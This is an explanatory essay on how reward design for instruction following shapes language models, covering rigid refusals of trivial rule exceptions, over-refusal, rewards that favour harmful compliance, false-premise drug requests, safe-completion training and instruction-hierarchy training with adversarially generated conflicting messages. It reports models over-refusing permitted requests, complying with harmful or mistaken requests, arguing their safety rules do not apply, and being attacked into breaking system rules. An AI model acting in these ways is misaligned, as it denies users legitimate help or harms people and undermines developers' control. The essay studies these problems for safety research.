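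The study, first released in March 2025, has ten such scenarios. Each one states a rule and describes six versions of a case that breaks it. In the flour scenario, the price ranges from $10.01 to $25. Other rules limit pizza deliveries to 10 miles, set a minimum credit score for a loan, or allow the return of a shirt only in its original condition. In one version of the shirt scenario, the shirt was torn when the customer received it, and 72.7% of people would have processed the return.

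People refused more often as the violation grew. When a pizza delivery was 0.01 miles outside the limit, 40.4% refused, and when it was 15 miles outside, 90.6% did. The models mostly refused in both cases. Across the 60 combinations of scenario and version, people refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60, than Claude models in 58, than Llama models in 55, and than Gemini models in 48. A checker that tests "no more than $10" also doesn't account for the size of a violation, since it returns the same fail for $10.01 and $25.

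Asking the models to reason more helped little. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average gap between GPT-4o-mini's refusal rates and people's from 45.3 percentage points to 40.6. When the researchers told GPT-4o to decide based on the consequences, it still refused to buy the flour, saying that spending an extra cent might upset the friend.

#### Verdicts or explanations

The researchers then fine-tuned two models on people's responses to a scenario. Some versions learned only from the yes-or-no verdicts, while others also learned from the reasons people gave, such as that the shirt's buyer wasn't at fault. The table shows how far each version was from people's refusal rates on average, in percentage points.

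| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Verdicts only | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Verdicts and explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Verdicts and explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

The claim in the paper's abstract that explanations are critical holds only for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closer to people's judgments when it learned from verdicts alone. Even for GPT-4o the comparison is uneven, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected many of the training sets. The versions trained on verdicts covered four scenarios with 303 responses each, and those trained on explanations covered five with only 50 each. The result for explanations is more impressive given the smaller amount of data, but the difference in scenarios makes the size of the benefit uncertain.

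The last row is more encouraging. On scenarios they hadn't trained on, both models stayed much closer to people's answers than their untrained versions did. The match got worse when the researchers shuffled the versions of each scenario, so that a model's answer about $25 flour might be compared with people's answers about $10.01 flour, so the models hadn't simply learned to say yes more often.

The Gemini result may matter most for a reward. Training on verdicts more than halved the gap, even though a verdict contains no more information than a checker's pass or fail. The verdicts were useful because they came from people who had considered the particular case.

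#### Whose exception is it?

People's answers are an imperfect guide to what a rule's author would want. Most of us can guess what a friend would say about a cent. But in another scenario, 79.1% of people said to give food stamps immediately to a family whose monthly income is one dollar above the limit. They may have been thinking of the family, and the agency that set the limit might disagree. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strict compliance may be better when exceptions have legal consequences or affect many other people.

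Everyone had to answer yes or no, so the format also excluded messaging the friend, which many people would do in practice.

Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, tried a longer prompt instead of fine-tuning, with instructions for GPT-4o to identify the user's goal, decide whether the rule was a hard constraint or a soft guideline, and compare the results of keeping and breaking it. GPT-4o's agreement with answers fixed in advance rose from 80% to 95%, a gain of only three cases out of 20. In the one remaining disagreement, a user wanted a smoke detector turned off for 15 minutes of maintenance. GPT-4o refused, although Khan's prepared answer was to agree. Khan then decided that the refusal was the better response, which makes it hard to treat the score as an exact measurement.

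### Did the reward make models rigid?

Most of this evidence comes from finished models and does not isolate the effect of the reward. The models went through several stages of training, and their developers publish little about the rewards they used. The 13 models in the study of exceptions date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

The fine-tuning results show that training can make a model more flexible, but not what made it inflexible. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote in 2025 that reinforcement learning seemed to have left models terrified of exceptions. But Karpathy seems to mean exceptions in the programming sense, errors that interrupt a program, since he also mentions a healthy development process. His remark is therefore weak support for a claim about exceptions to rules, as in the flour example.

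OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* gives the clearest statement from a developer. It reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.1, released in 2025, to follow instructions more literally than earlier models, which inferred more freely what users meant. It doesn't describe the reward used in that training. GPT-4o was one of those earlier models and still wouldn't spend the extra cent, so whatever made it so strict was in place before the change OpenAI describes.

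A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one with checkers and one without, then give both models the flour and AirPods prompts. The before-and-after experiments on IF-RLVR measured how well models answered the request, which is related but doesn't cover wishes the prompt leaves out. Until someone tests unstated wishes the same way, the argument that a checker reward encourages rigidity is based mainly on what the reward doesn't score.

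### When inferring serves a person better than obeying

Whether a model should ever depart from an instruction is a separate matter from why it doesn't. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out the conditions under which departing from orders helps the person who gives them. Their model has a person and a robot, by which they mean any autonomous system. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot decides what to do. The value of action a in situation s is

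R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a)

where φ lists the features of the action, such as its price, and θ holds the weight that the person gives to each feature. The person knows θ, and the robot doesn't. Both want R to be high.

People make mistakes, so the person orders each action with a probability proportional to exp(R(s, a) / β). The person nearly always orders the best action when β is close to 0, and the orders become almost random when β is very large.

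An obedient robot does whatever the person orders. An inferring robot uses the orders so far to estimate θ, and takes the action that is best according to its estimate. Milli and colleagues define the autonomy advantage as

Δ = average of [ R(s, robot's action) − R(s, ordered action) ]

They prove that if the robot's model of the person is correct and it uses the average of θ over everything it believes possible, Δ is never negative. Since R is linear in θ, an action's expected value is its value at the average θ, and the robot picks the action with the highest expected value. Obeying is one of the actions it compares, so on average the robot can't do worse than if it obeyed. They also prove that blind obedience is the best policy only if the person never makes a mistake.

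The advantage depends on some disobedience, because Δ is 0 whenever the robot obeys. In the simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only correct orders. A more erratic person had more to gain in the end, but the robot took longer to learn what that person wanted.

#### When the robot's picture is wrong

Suppose the flour is worth $15 to the friend. Buying it for $10.01 leaves the friend $4.99 better off, while obeying gains them nothing. A robot that has learned the flour's value from earlier errands should buy it. But suppose the cake is for a contest that disqualifies any entry with an ingredient costing more than $10. Then the flour is useless to the friend, and buying it wastes $10.01. If the robot's list of features leaves out contest rules, it can't correct this mistake however long it watches the friend shop.

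Milli and colleagues simulated both kinds of error in the robot's list of features. Robots that were missing features disobeyed too often, and their autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning that an obedient robot would have served the person better. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary, because a longer list makes it easier to find preferences under which an order makes sense. They still did better than blindly obedient robots.

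They also propose a way for the robot to detect that it lacks a feature. A robot that estimates θ by maximum likelihood, a common method, should agree with almost any sensible first order. So the robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how often its own estimate would have agreed with a first order. If it would often have disagreed, it probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that systems should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

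A language model has read about baking contests, so it has a long list of features, but it doesn't know this particular friend. The theory also fits written instructions imperfectly, because it assumes the person sees the available actions before giving each order. The friend set the $10 limit before anyone knew the price. The formula for mistakes doesn't represent this lack of foresight, which probably makes the rule a poorer guide to the friend's wishes than a fresh order would be.

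### What developers want from their models

A company that builds software on a language model may send it the same instructions thousands of times a day. If the model follows them literally, the company can find out what a prompt does by testing it, whereas a model that guesses at their purpose may guess differently on the next input. OpenAI presents GPT-4.1's literalness as an advantage for this reason, saying that one firm sentence of clarification almost always corrects unexpected behavior.

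Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.8 in similar terms. The model interprets prompts literally, especially at lower effort settings. It doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another or infer requests the user didn't make. Anthropic considers the resulting precision a benefit.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements of principle put more weight on intent. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask when appropriate. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it expects agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to consider the goals behind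 a request, not only its wording.

These aims conflict less than they seem to, because the right choice depends largely on whether an action can be undone. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that the Astra version may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. For long tasks, it recommends telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and carry on. The model should stop only if the scope changes significantly, it can't proceed, the user has a decision to make, or the next action is destructive or irreversible. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* gives nearly the same advice. It also notes that Fable 5 occasionally takes too much initiative and does things nobody requested, such as drafting an email.

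Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* also advises users to give reasons for their instructions. It compares a bare instruction never to use ellipses with one that includes the reason, which is that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and won't be able to pronounce them. Given that reason, a model can also avoid other symbols the engine might mispronounce, and it has grounds for using an ellipsis if the user later asks for a printed version.

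A stated reason also changes what a reward can measure. If the parent adds "I'll be reading this to a six-year-old", a rubric drawn from the prompt can include a criterion for that audience, and the explanation for the child will then outscore the one for physicists. But users can explain only what they have thought of. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* describes Fable 5 as the first model whose work is limited by how well the user can clarify such unknowns, and warns that some appear only late in the job.

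## Harmful requests under a reward for compliance

A user can state exactly what they want and still ask for something the model shouldn't do. Suppose the full prompt for the threatening letter is "Write a letter threatening my neighbour, in exactly three sentences, using the word fence." The checkers for the sky prompt would work here almost unchanged, and the reward would not depend on whether the model should write the letter.

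### How a refusal loses

Suppose the policy writes four responses, one a threatening letter that meets both constraints and three that say "I can't help with that." The letter earns 1, and each refusal earns 0 because it has one sentence and doesn't mention a fence. Under GRPO, the letter has an advantage of 1.73 and each refusal −0.58, so the update makes the letter more likely and the refusals less likely.

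This conclusion follows from the reward formula rather than from an experiment, and how much it matters depends on how many harmful requests the training data contains. Pyatkin and colleagues sampled their requests at random from the Tülu 3 demonstration data and don't mention a safety filter. Lambert and colleagues report that 110,983 of the 939,344 prompts in that data (about 12%) belong to a category for safety and non-compliance. If the sampling was uniform, a training set of 60,000 to 100,000 prompts would include roughly 7,000 to 12,000 from this category. The number of harmful requests is probably lower, since the category also covers questions that are merely out of scope. The estimate doesn't apply to Tülu 3's own training with checkers, which used requests from an older collection.

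The policy also has to comply at least once. If every response in a group is the same short refusal, they all earn 0 and the update does nothing. A policy that complies 1% of the time produces at least one compliant response in about 15% of groups of 16. If that one response passes the checks and the 15 refusals fail, its advantage is 3.87, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which is small here. The training algorithm in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on its next family of models, omits this division, so the advantage would be only 0.94.

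Difficulty filters could make this worse. For its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the OLMo team removed prompts that the model already solved more than 62.5% of the time. A harmful prompt that the model usually refuses has a low pass rate, so this filter would keep it along with the hard prompts that are worth training on.

But a refusal can also pass the checks, as this one does: "I won't write a threat about the fence. Threats can be a crime. I can help you write a civil letter instead." It has three sentences and the required word, so it gets the same reward as the threat. If the policy produces refusals like this often enough, the reward will train it to refuse in the requested format. That depends partly on the constraint, because a minimum of 972 words is hard to meet while refusing, but any short refusal meets a limit of three sentences.

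A short refusal would meet that limit even if the user had only asked why the sky is blue. Refusing a harmless, permitted instruction is over-refusal, the opposite error. A checker can reward it for the same reason it can reward "config" as an explanation of some code.

#### What the KL penalty allows

The starting model refuses the letter, so a penalty for drifting away from the starting model might seem to protect the refusal. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derive what the penalty permits. The policy that maximises the average reward minus the penalty gives each kind of response r the probability

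p*(r) = p_ref(r) · exp( g(r) / β ) / Z

where p_ref(r) is its probability under the starting model, g(r) is its chance of earning a reward of 1, β is the weight of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model writes the threatening letter 1% of the time and refuses otherwise, the letter always passes, and the refusals always fail. With β at 0.1, the best policy under this formula writes the letter 99.6% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, but the penalty only makes the change more expensive. It doesn't make refusing the better choice.

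Cho and colleagues also prove that the average safety of the responses changes by at most

|Cov(s, w)| / E[w], with w = exp( g / β )

where s is the safety of a response, and the covariance and the mean are taken over the starting model's responses. If success and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. That is a reasonable assumption for arithmetic, where a right answer and a wrong one are equally harmless. It fails for the letter, because the responses that succeed are the unsafe ones. The paper has a second bound for cases without independence, but in this example it allows a change of up to 9.9 in a safety rate that can't change by more than 1.

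### Safety scores before and after

The Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 reports both give safety scores for each stage of training. Only the last stage used checkers.

| Model | After demonstrations | After preferences | After verifiable rewards | Change in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | −1.7 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 | −0.7 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 | +1.2 |
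| OLMo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | +3.0 |
| OLMo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | +3.5 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | +0.6 |

Safety fell in three of the seven models and rose in four. In all three Tülu models, the preference stage lowered safety by more than the final stage did, so the checkers probably weren't the main cause of the decline there. The largest change came when the OLMo team continued training Think 32B from 750 steps to 2,300. Its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, while its score on IFBench, which measures constraint following, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. A large amount of training that includes checkers therefore doesn't have to erode refusals.

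These scores don't isolate the checkers' effect, because OLMo 3's last stage mixed constraint prompts with mathematics, code and general chat, and a language model scored the quality of the chat responses. Constraint prompts made up 29% of the data for the Think models and 22% for the Instruct models. None of the datasets has a safety label, but the model scoring chat responses may well give a sensible refusal a higher score than a harmful answer. The scores are also averages, so a small change could hide a loss on one kind of harmful request and a gain on another.

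Neither report isolates the instruction-following reward as the cause of any change in safety. Pyatkin and colleagues came closest. They trained Tülu-3-8B-DPO, which had a safety score of 87.2, with constraint checkers as the only reward, but published the trained model's scores on chat, mathematics and general knowledge, not on safety. Running the same safety tests on the trained model would take little compute and would show how much the derivation matters in practice.

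#### Verifiable rewards for mathematics and code

Cho and colleagues isolated the effect of a verifiable reward, but for mathematics and code. They tested Qwen2.5 models on five sets of unsafe prompts before and after training. One classifier rated the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 4, and another decided whether the response was harmful at all. On average, training with verifiable rewards barely changed the rating (−0.02) and lowered the share of harmful responses by 3 percentage points. In two models trained instead on demonstrations of reasoning, the rating rose by 0.83 and the share of harmful responses by 25 percentage points.

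The average doesn't show that the models changed in different directions. On the largest set, the share of harmful responses fell from 62.6% to 38.0% for a mathematics model that had never learned to refuse reliably. But after two instruction-tuned models trained only on mathematics, it rose from 14.3% to 17.1% for the one with 7 billion parameters and from 9.9% to 15.7% for the one with 32 billion. The paper's claim that verifiable rewards maintain safety is too strong for these two models, which are closer to what a developer would start from.

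These results provide little evidence about constraint checkers. A model rarely has a reason to refuse a mathematics problem, so the reward seldom conflicts with refusal.

### Does harmless compliance spread to harmful requests?

Rewarding a model thousands of times for doing what it's told might make it more willing to do anything it's asked, even if the training data contains no harmful prompts. This worry predates training with checkers. In 2024, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could compromise a model's safety even when users didn't intend it to and the data looked benign. Cho and colleagues start from that result, and their findings for the two models they tested that had learned from demonstrations are consistent with it.

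In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) looked for a similar effect at different stages of training. They varied the number of examples of harmless compliance in a prompt, held the rest fixed, and measured how often the model complied with a harmful request at the end. They tested three checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B on 1,404 harmful requests.

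For the checkpoint trained only on demonstrations, increasing the number of harmless examples increased harmful compliance. The effect was statistically clear but small, with each doubling raising the odds of compliance by about 7%. The effect disappeared after preference training and didn't return after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which also lowered harmful compliance overall.

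This is mildly reassuring about the last stage, but the experiment tested each checkpoint with examples of compliance in the prompt, and rewarding compliance during training may have a different effect. The effect of harmless examples also varied between models. They reduced harmful compliance in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B but slightly increased it in GPT-OSS-20B.

#### When the reward favours harmful answers

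Khursheed and colleagues tested the more direct case of rewarding harmful answers themselves. They trained gpt-oss-20b with a judge that rewarded compliant, comprehensive responses, including responses to harmful requests presented in one particular form. They penalized compliance with the same requests in their ordinary form. After 60 training steps, the model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new requests in the rewarded form, up from 8%. It still refused nearly all ordinary harmful requests, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the change.

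Character training, which teaches a model to act consistently with a written constitution, slowed the rise in harmful answers at first. The constitution included a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm. After 60 steps of the same training, models that had first gone through character training gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests, compared with 82% for the original model. After 120 steps the two rates were about equal. Rewarding the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the rise further, but their rate of harmful answers still reached 65%.

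Character training without the rule against harm slowed the model about as much, so the rule itself didn't cause the delay. Before giving a harmful answer, the character-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply 92% of the time, compared with 34% for the original model. In one case, a character-trained model argued that its rules didn't apply because the weapon in question was small.

The researchers set out to reward harm, unlike a developer who attaches word counts to ordinary requests. But their judge scored compliance and completeness rather than harm itself, and it rewarded harmful responses because the researchers applied it to harmful requests. A judge for instruction following would also reward harmful responses if harmful prompts got into the training data and it had no safety criterion.

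### Requests with a false premise

A request can also be dangerous because it is mistaken. "Explain in three sentences why patients should switch from Tylenol to acetaminophen" is not malicious, but it wrongly assumes that Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen, is a different drug. Complying would mean inventing a difference, and a patient who believed it might take both.

Chen, Gao and colleagues tested requests of this kind in *When Helpfulness Backfires*, published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. They gave five language models prompts that treated two names for the same drug as if they were different drugs. The models had the knowledge to recognise the mistake, but they complied with up to 100% of the requests. They refused more often when told they were allowed to refuse and reminded to recall the facts first, and also after fine-tuning on examples of illogical requests. The study doesn't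 separate the effect of the reward from that of the rest of the models' training, and some of the behaviour may be closer to sycophancy than to obedience.

For the Tylenol prompt, a checker that only counts sentences gives the same reward to a correct three-sentence answer, "These are the same drug. Tylenol is a brand name for acetaminophen. Taking both could lead to an overdose.", as to an invented answer of the same length. A judge that follows the user's wording more closely does more damage here, because a rubric drawn from the prompt would probably include a criterion such as "gives reasons for switching", which the invented answer meets and the correct one doesn't.

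### Scoring a refusal

The simplest protection is to remove harmful prompts before training with checkers. That stops the checkers from rewarding the threatening letter, but it gives the policy no practice at refusing. Deciding what to remove can also be hard. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) filtered the demonstrations used to train small models, aiming to drop those that made the models less safe. For Qwen 3 1.7B, the success rate of one kind of attack fell from 47.7% to 37.0%, and the IFEval score was no lower than after removing examples at random. Using a language model to judge what to remove left the attack's success rate at 47.3%. The examples that weaken refusals may therefore not be the ones that look dangerous to a judge. These results come from training on demonstrations, so a filter for reinforcement learning might need different criteria.

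#### Adding safety to a rubric

Another option is to keep the harmful prompts and change how the judge scores them. Just adding a criterion doesn't work well. A rubric drawn from the letter prompt requires a threat, three sentences and the word "fence". The threatening letter meets all three criteria and "I can't help with that" meets none. If the developer adds "contains no threat" with weight w and keeps the other weights at 1, the letter scores 3/(3 + w) and the refusal scores w/(3 + w). The refusal scores higher only if w is greater than 3, and a prompt with more constraints needs a larger weight.

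If a rubric both requires a threat and forbids one, every response scores 0 under an all-or-nothing reward, however the criteria are weighted, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. For a harmful request, the rubric has to describe a good refusal instead of the response the user asked for. It might require the response to decline to write the threat, explain briefly, and offer to help with a civil letter. But applying those criteria to a harmless complaint about a fence would teach the policy to over-refuse. Someone still has to decide which requests are harmful, and the reward will reinforce any mistakes they make.

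OpenAI's rule-based rewards, published in 2024, take a related approach. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) say the method divides a safety policy into clauses so that the model gets detailed feedback on each one. The method resembles a rubric whose criteria come from the developer's policy rather than the user's prompt.

The two judgments can also come from separate models. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter model scores how useful a response is, and an 8-billion-parameter model penalises unsafe responses. Experts labelled the safety model's training data, which consists of adversarial prompts and harmful responses. Data like this contains few harmless requests that only sound dangerous, so avoiding over-refusal probably depends mostly on the model that scores usefulness.

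To address both errors, *Every Sample Counts* (2026) fine-tunes a model on demonstrations while requiring the probability of a refusal to be high for each unsafe prompt and low for each safe one. In evaluation, the researchers counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Like other code checks, this one can misclassify responses. A response that opens "I'm sorry to hear about your fence" and then supplies the threat would count as a refusal, while one that opens "I won't threaten your neighbour" might not.

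### Safe completions

In OpenAI's safe-completion training, which it used for GPT-5, the judge does not grade whether the model should have refused. Yuan and colleagues argue that training on refusals makes the decision depend too much on how the prompt sounds. OpenAI's earlier model o3 could answer one request in full and refuse another that asked for the same information. This is a particular problem for dual-use requests, such as many questions about biology and computer security, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. If the only options are full compliance and refusal, a model must either turn away legitimate researchers or give dangerous detail to anyone whose request sounds harmless.

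The training has two stages. The model first learns from demonstrations of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, two reward models score each response, and the reward is the product of their scores:

reward = h · s

The safety score s runs from 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's content policy to 1 for full compliance. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A response can score high on h by doing what the user asked, or by serving the user's wellbeing and underlying goals in some other way, such as explaining a refusal well and offering a safe alternative.

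The scores below are invented, but they show how the formula would treat four responses to the letter prompt.

| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threatening letter | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A stern letter with a veiled threat | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A refusal to threaten, with a civil letter about the fence | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

The civil letter scores highest, and the open threat scores 0 however well it is written. A bare refusal to explain why the sky is blue would also score close to 0, because it is safe but useless. The formula therefore discourages over-refusal without anyone labelling the request as harmless. Its weakness is that the veiled threat scores four times as high as the bare refusal in the table, so a policy that hasn't yet learned to write the civil letter could move towards responses that are slightly unsafe but useful.

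#### Measured effects

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and keeping everything else the same. A reasoning model graded both versions' responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. Its safe responses were also more helpful, by more than a point on a four-point scale when the prompt was malicious.

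That last gain comes partly from the scale, on which a hard refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores at least 2. The reward had trained the model to give such advice, so its score was almost guaranteed to rise.

Better evidence comes from outside reviewers who compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. Three to five people judged each comparison.

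| | Refusal training | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The first two columns are the controlled comparison. Safety improves slightly there, and Yuan and colleagues describe the two versions as matched. Helpfulness improves substantially. The last two columns compare released models that differ in many other ways, so they are weaker evidence about the training method.

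The method also seems to make the remaining failures less serious. In the controlled comparison, reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer of the safe-completion version's responses. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion version did worse in one area, giving unsafe responses slightly more often to malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were probably of low severity. That would fit a reward that gives partial credit for mildly unsafe but useful answers, though they don't test this explanation.

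The results also depend on what OpenAI counts as unsafe. It revised its policy on illicit behaviour so that a response is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to harm, not merely because the user asked for advice about wrongdoing. A general overview of how car thieves work is now allowed. If the user states an intention to hurt someone, the model should still refuse, even when the information would otherwise be permitted. A judge can apply this rule, but the reward can only be as good as the policy, which in this case was written by the developer rather than the user.

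## Rewarding obedience to the right instruction when instructions conflict

In a deployed product, several parties give a language model instructions. The model's provider writes a system message, the company that builds the app writes a developer message, and the user types a request. A tool message, such as web search results, may also contain instructions from strangers.

Suppose the system message bans the word "scatter", and the parent types the usual prompt: "Explain why the sky is blue, in exactly three sentences, using the word scatter." No response can obey both messages, so "follow instructions" has no definite meaning here until somebody decides which message wins. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) separates the two problems. Instruction following is about whether a response satisfies an instruction, and the instruction hierarchy is about which instruction prevails. Wallace and colleagues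 at OpenAI proposed such a hierarchy in 2024, and with the developer level that OpenAI added later, the order is

system > developer > user > tool

### A shrinking set of allowed responses

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a dataset that OpenAI released in March 2026 for training models to respect this order. They define the rule with sets. B₀ contains every possible response, and Cᵢ contains the responses that satisfy the i-th source, counting from the top. Then

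```
Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ    if some response is in both sets
Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁         otherwise
```

Each source can narrow the set that the sources above it have left, but can't empty it or add anything back.

In the example, the system message rules out every response containing "scatter". The parent then asks the model to explain the sky in three sentences and to use the word "scatter". Many of the remaining responses explain the sky in three sentences, but none contain "scatter", so the model ignores the instruction to use it and writes a three-sentence explanation in other words, perhaps saying that air bounces blue light around more than red.

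This only works if the parent's instructions go through the formula one at a time. As written, the formula puts everything a source asks for into a single set. No response without "scatter" satisfies all three of the parent's instructions, so the formula would discard the whole prompt and allow a reply about tiramisu. The researchers write that the model should ignore the conflicting instructions, which suggests that they mean to discard only those.

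The table compares three rewards for the example. The last column shows the reward from an IH-Challenge-style grader, which tests only whether the response follows the system message's rule.

| Response | Checkers for the parent's two constraints | Allowed by the priority rule? | Grader for the system rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sentence explanation with "scatter" | 1 | No | 0 |
| Three-sentence explanation without it | 0.5 | Yes | 1 |
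| "I can't help with that." | 0 | No | 1 |

The parent's checkers favour the response that breaks the system rule. The grader fixes this, but it gives a needless refusal full marks.

### Easy tasks, code graders and benign requests

Each IH-Challenge task has a high-priority message, a Python grader and a blank space for a lower-priority message. During training, a second model fills the space with a message meant to make the policy (the model being trained) break the rule in the high-priority message. The second model tests drafts on the current policy, so the conflicts get harder as the policy improves. The policy then writes several responses, and the grader scores them.

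The high-priority rules are simple, such as including the word "kiwi", writing valid JSON or keeping a PIN secret. If a rule required counting thousands of words, a failure could mean that the model obeyed the wrong message or that it lost count, and the reward would train both skills at once. Guo and colleagues criticize an earlier dataset for this problem because it used IFEval's instructions as the high-priority rules. They also think that dataset is more likely to cause over-refusal.

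Because the grader depends only on the high-priority message, the researchers could write and test it before any conflicting message existed. A language model drafted each task along with its grader and sample responses that should pass or should fail. The researchers kept the tasks whose graders sorted the samples correctly, then reviewed those tasks by hand.

To keep a model from scoring well by refusing, the training mix includes requests that look forbidden but aren't. In one, the system message contains a secret PIN and the user asks for a dummy PIN for testing. Giving a made-up number breaks no rule, and a refusal scores zero. The table shows what these requests contribute by comparing results when tasks are removed from the training mix. Higher is better in every column.

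| Training tasks | Robustness to conflicts | Avoiding over-refusal | Helpfulness in safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.773 |
| No benign requests | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.613 |
| No benign requests and no single-rule tasks | 0.924 | 0.899 | 0.751 |

A developer who measured only robustness would have dropped the benign requests and ended up with a much less helpful model. The last row suggests that over-refusal came mainly from tasks with a single rule. This makes sense, because a bare refusal keeps a PIN secret but fails a task that also requires JSON and the word "kiwi". If so, combining rules alone gives some protection against over-refusal.

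#### Why the researchers chose code

Conflicts between instructions can be subtle, and Guo and colleagues considered judges too easy to exploit as a reward. They give two examples of a judge misjudging a conflict. In one, the system message allowed only the labels "positive", "negative" and "neutral", and a lower-priority message asked for a capital letter. The model answered "positive", as the system message required, but the judge marked it as a violation. In the other, the judge penalised a model for continuing to write JSON after a lower-priority message told it to stop.

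Both errors penalise correct behaviour, whereas the judges in the earlier experiments mostly erred by missing violations. Two examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but in training, errors like these would push the policy towards obeying the wrong message.

A code grader's result still depends on how its programmer defines a violation. In a sample conversation from the paper, the system message bans the word "pixel" and the model writes "pixels per inch". As with "scatter" and "scattered", whether this is a violation depends on whether the ban covers other forms of the word.

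### What the training changed

The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on these tasks, together with a small number of ordinary ones to preserve its other abilities, and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R.

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, average of 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| System message against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System message against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
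| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Some of the 16 benchmarks closely resemble the training tasks, so the average partly reflects training on similar tasks. In a harder test, 127 people tried to make the models break their rules and earned a bonus for succeeding. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one. But when the researchers trained another model specifically to defeat GPT-5-Mini-R, the attacking model's success rate rose steadily.

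#### From word bans to safety policies

A ban on one word has little in common with a policy on illegal activity, and code can't grade whether a response follows the policy. The researchers' explanation is that an unsafe request usually comes from the user and conflicts with a safety policy in the system message, so a model that handles such conflicts better will also be safer.

The easy tasks probably helped with this. GPT-5-Mini could already write JSON or plain text on demand, so the reward depended mainly on which message it obeyed, and that choice is much the same for any topic. In IF-RLVR, by contrast, the reward depends on whether the model can meet a difficult constraint, and the gains were largely limited to constraints that code can check. No experiment has directly compared the two explanations.

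GPT-5-Mini-R did not improve on conflicts between system and developer messages, although a score of 0.86 left room for improvement. A model that had learned the whole order of priority should have improved there too, so GPT-5-Mini-R may partly have learned to give the user's messages less weight. It did not simply refuse more, since its helpfulness in the safety tests did not fall and its score on an outside test of over-refusal barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.90.

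#### What the preference losses may mean

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists the lower chat scores under the heading "No capability regressions". The heading is fair for science and mathematics, but on questions chosen to represent ChatGPT conversations, the trained model won about five fewer of every hundred comparisons. The preference score, which mostly reflects style, fell by 0.06.

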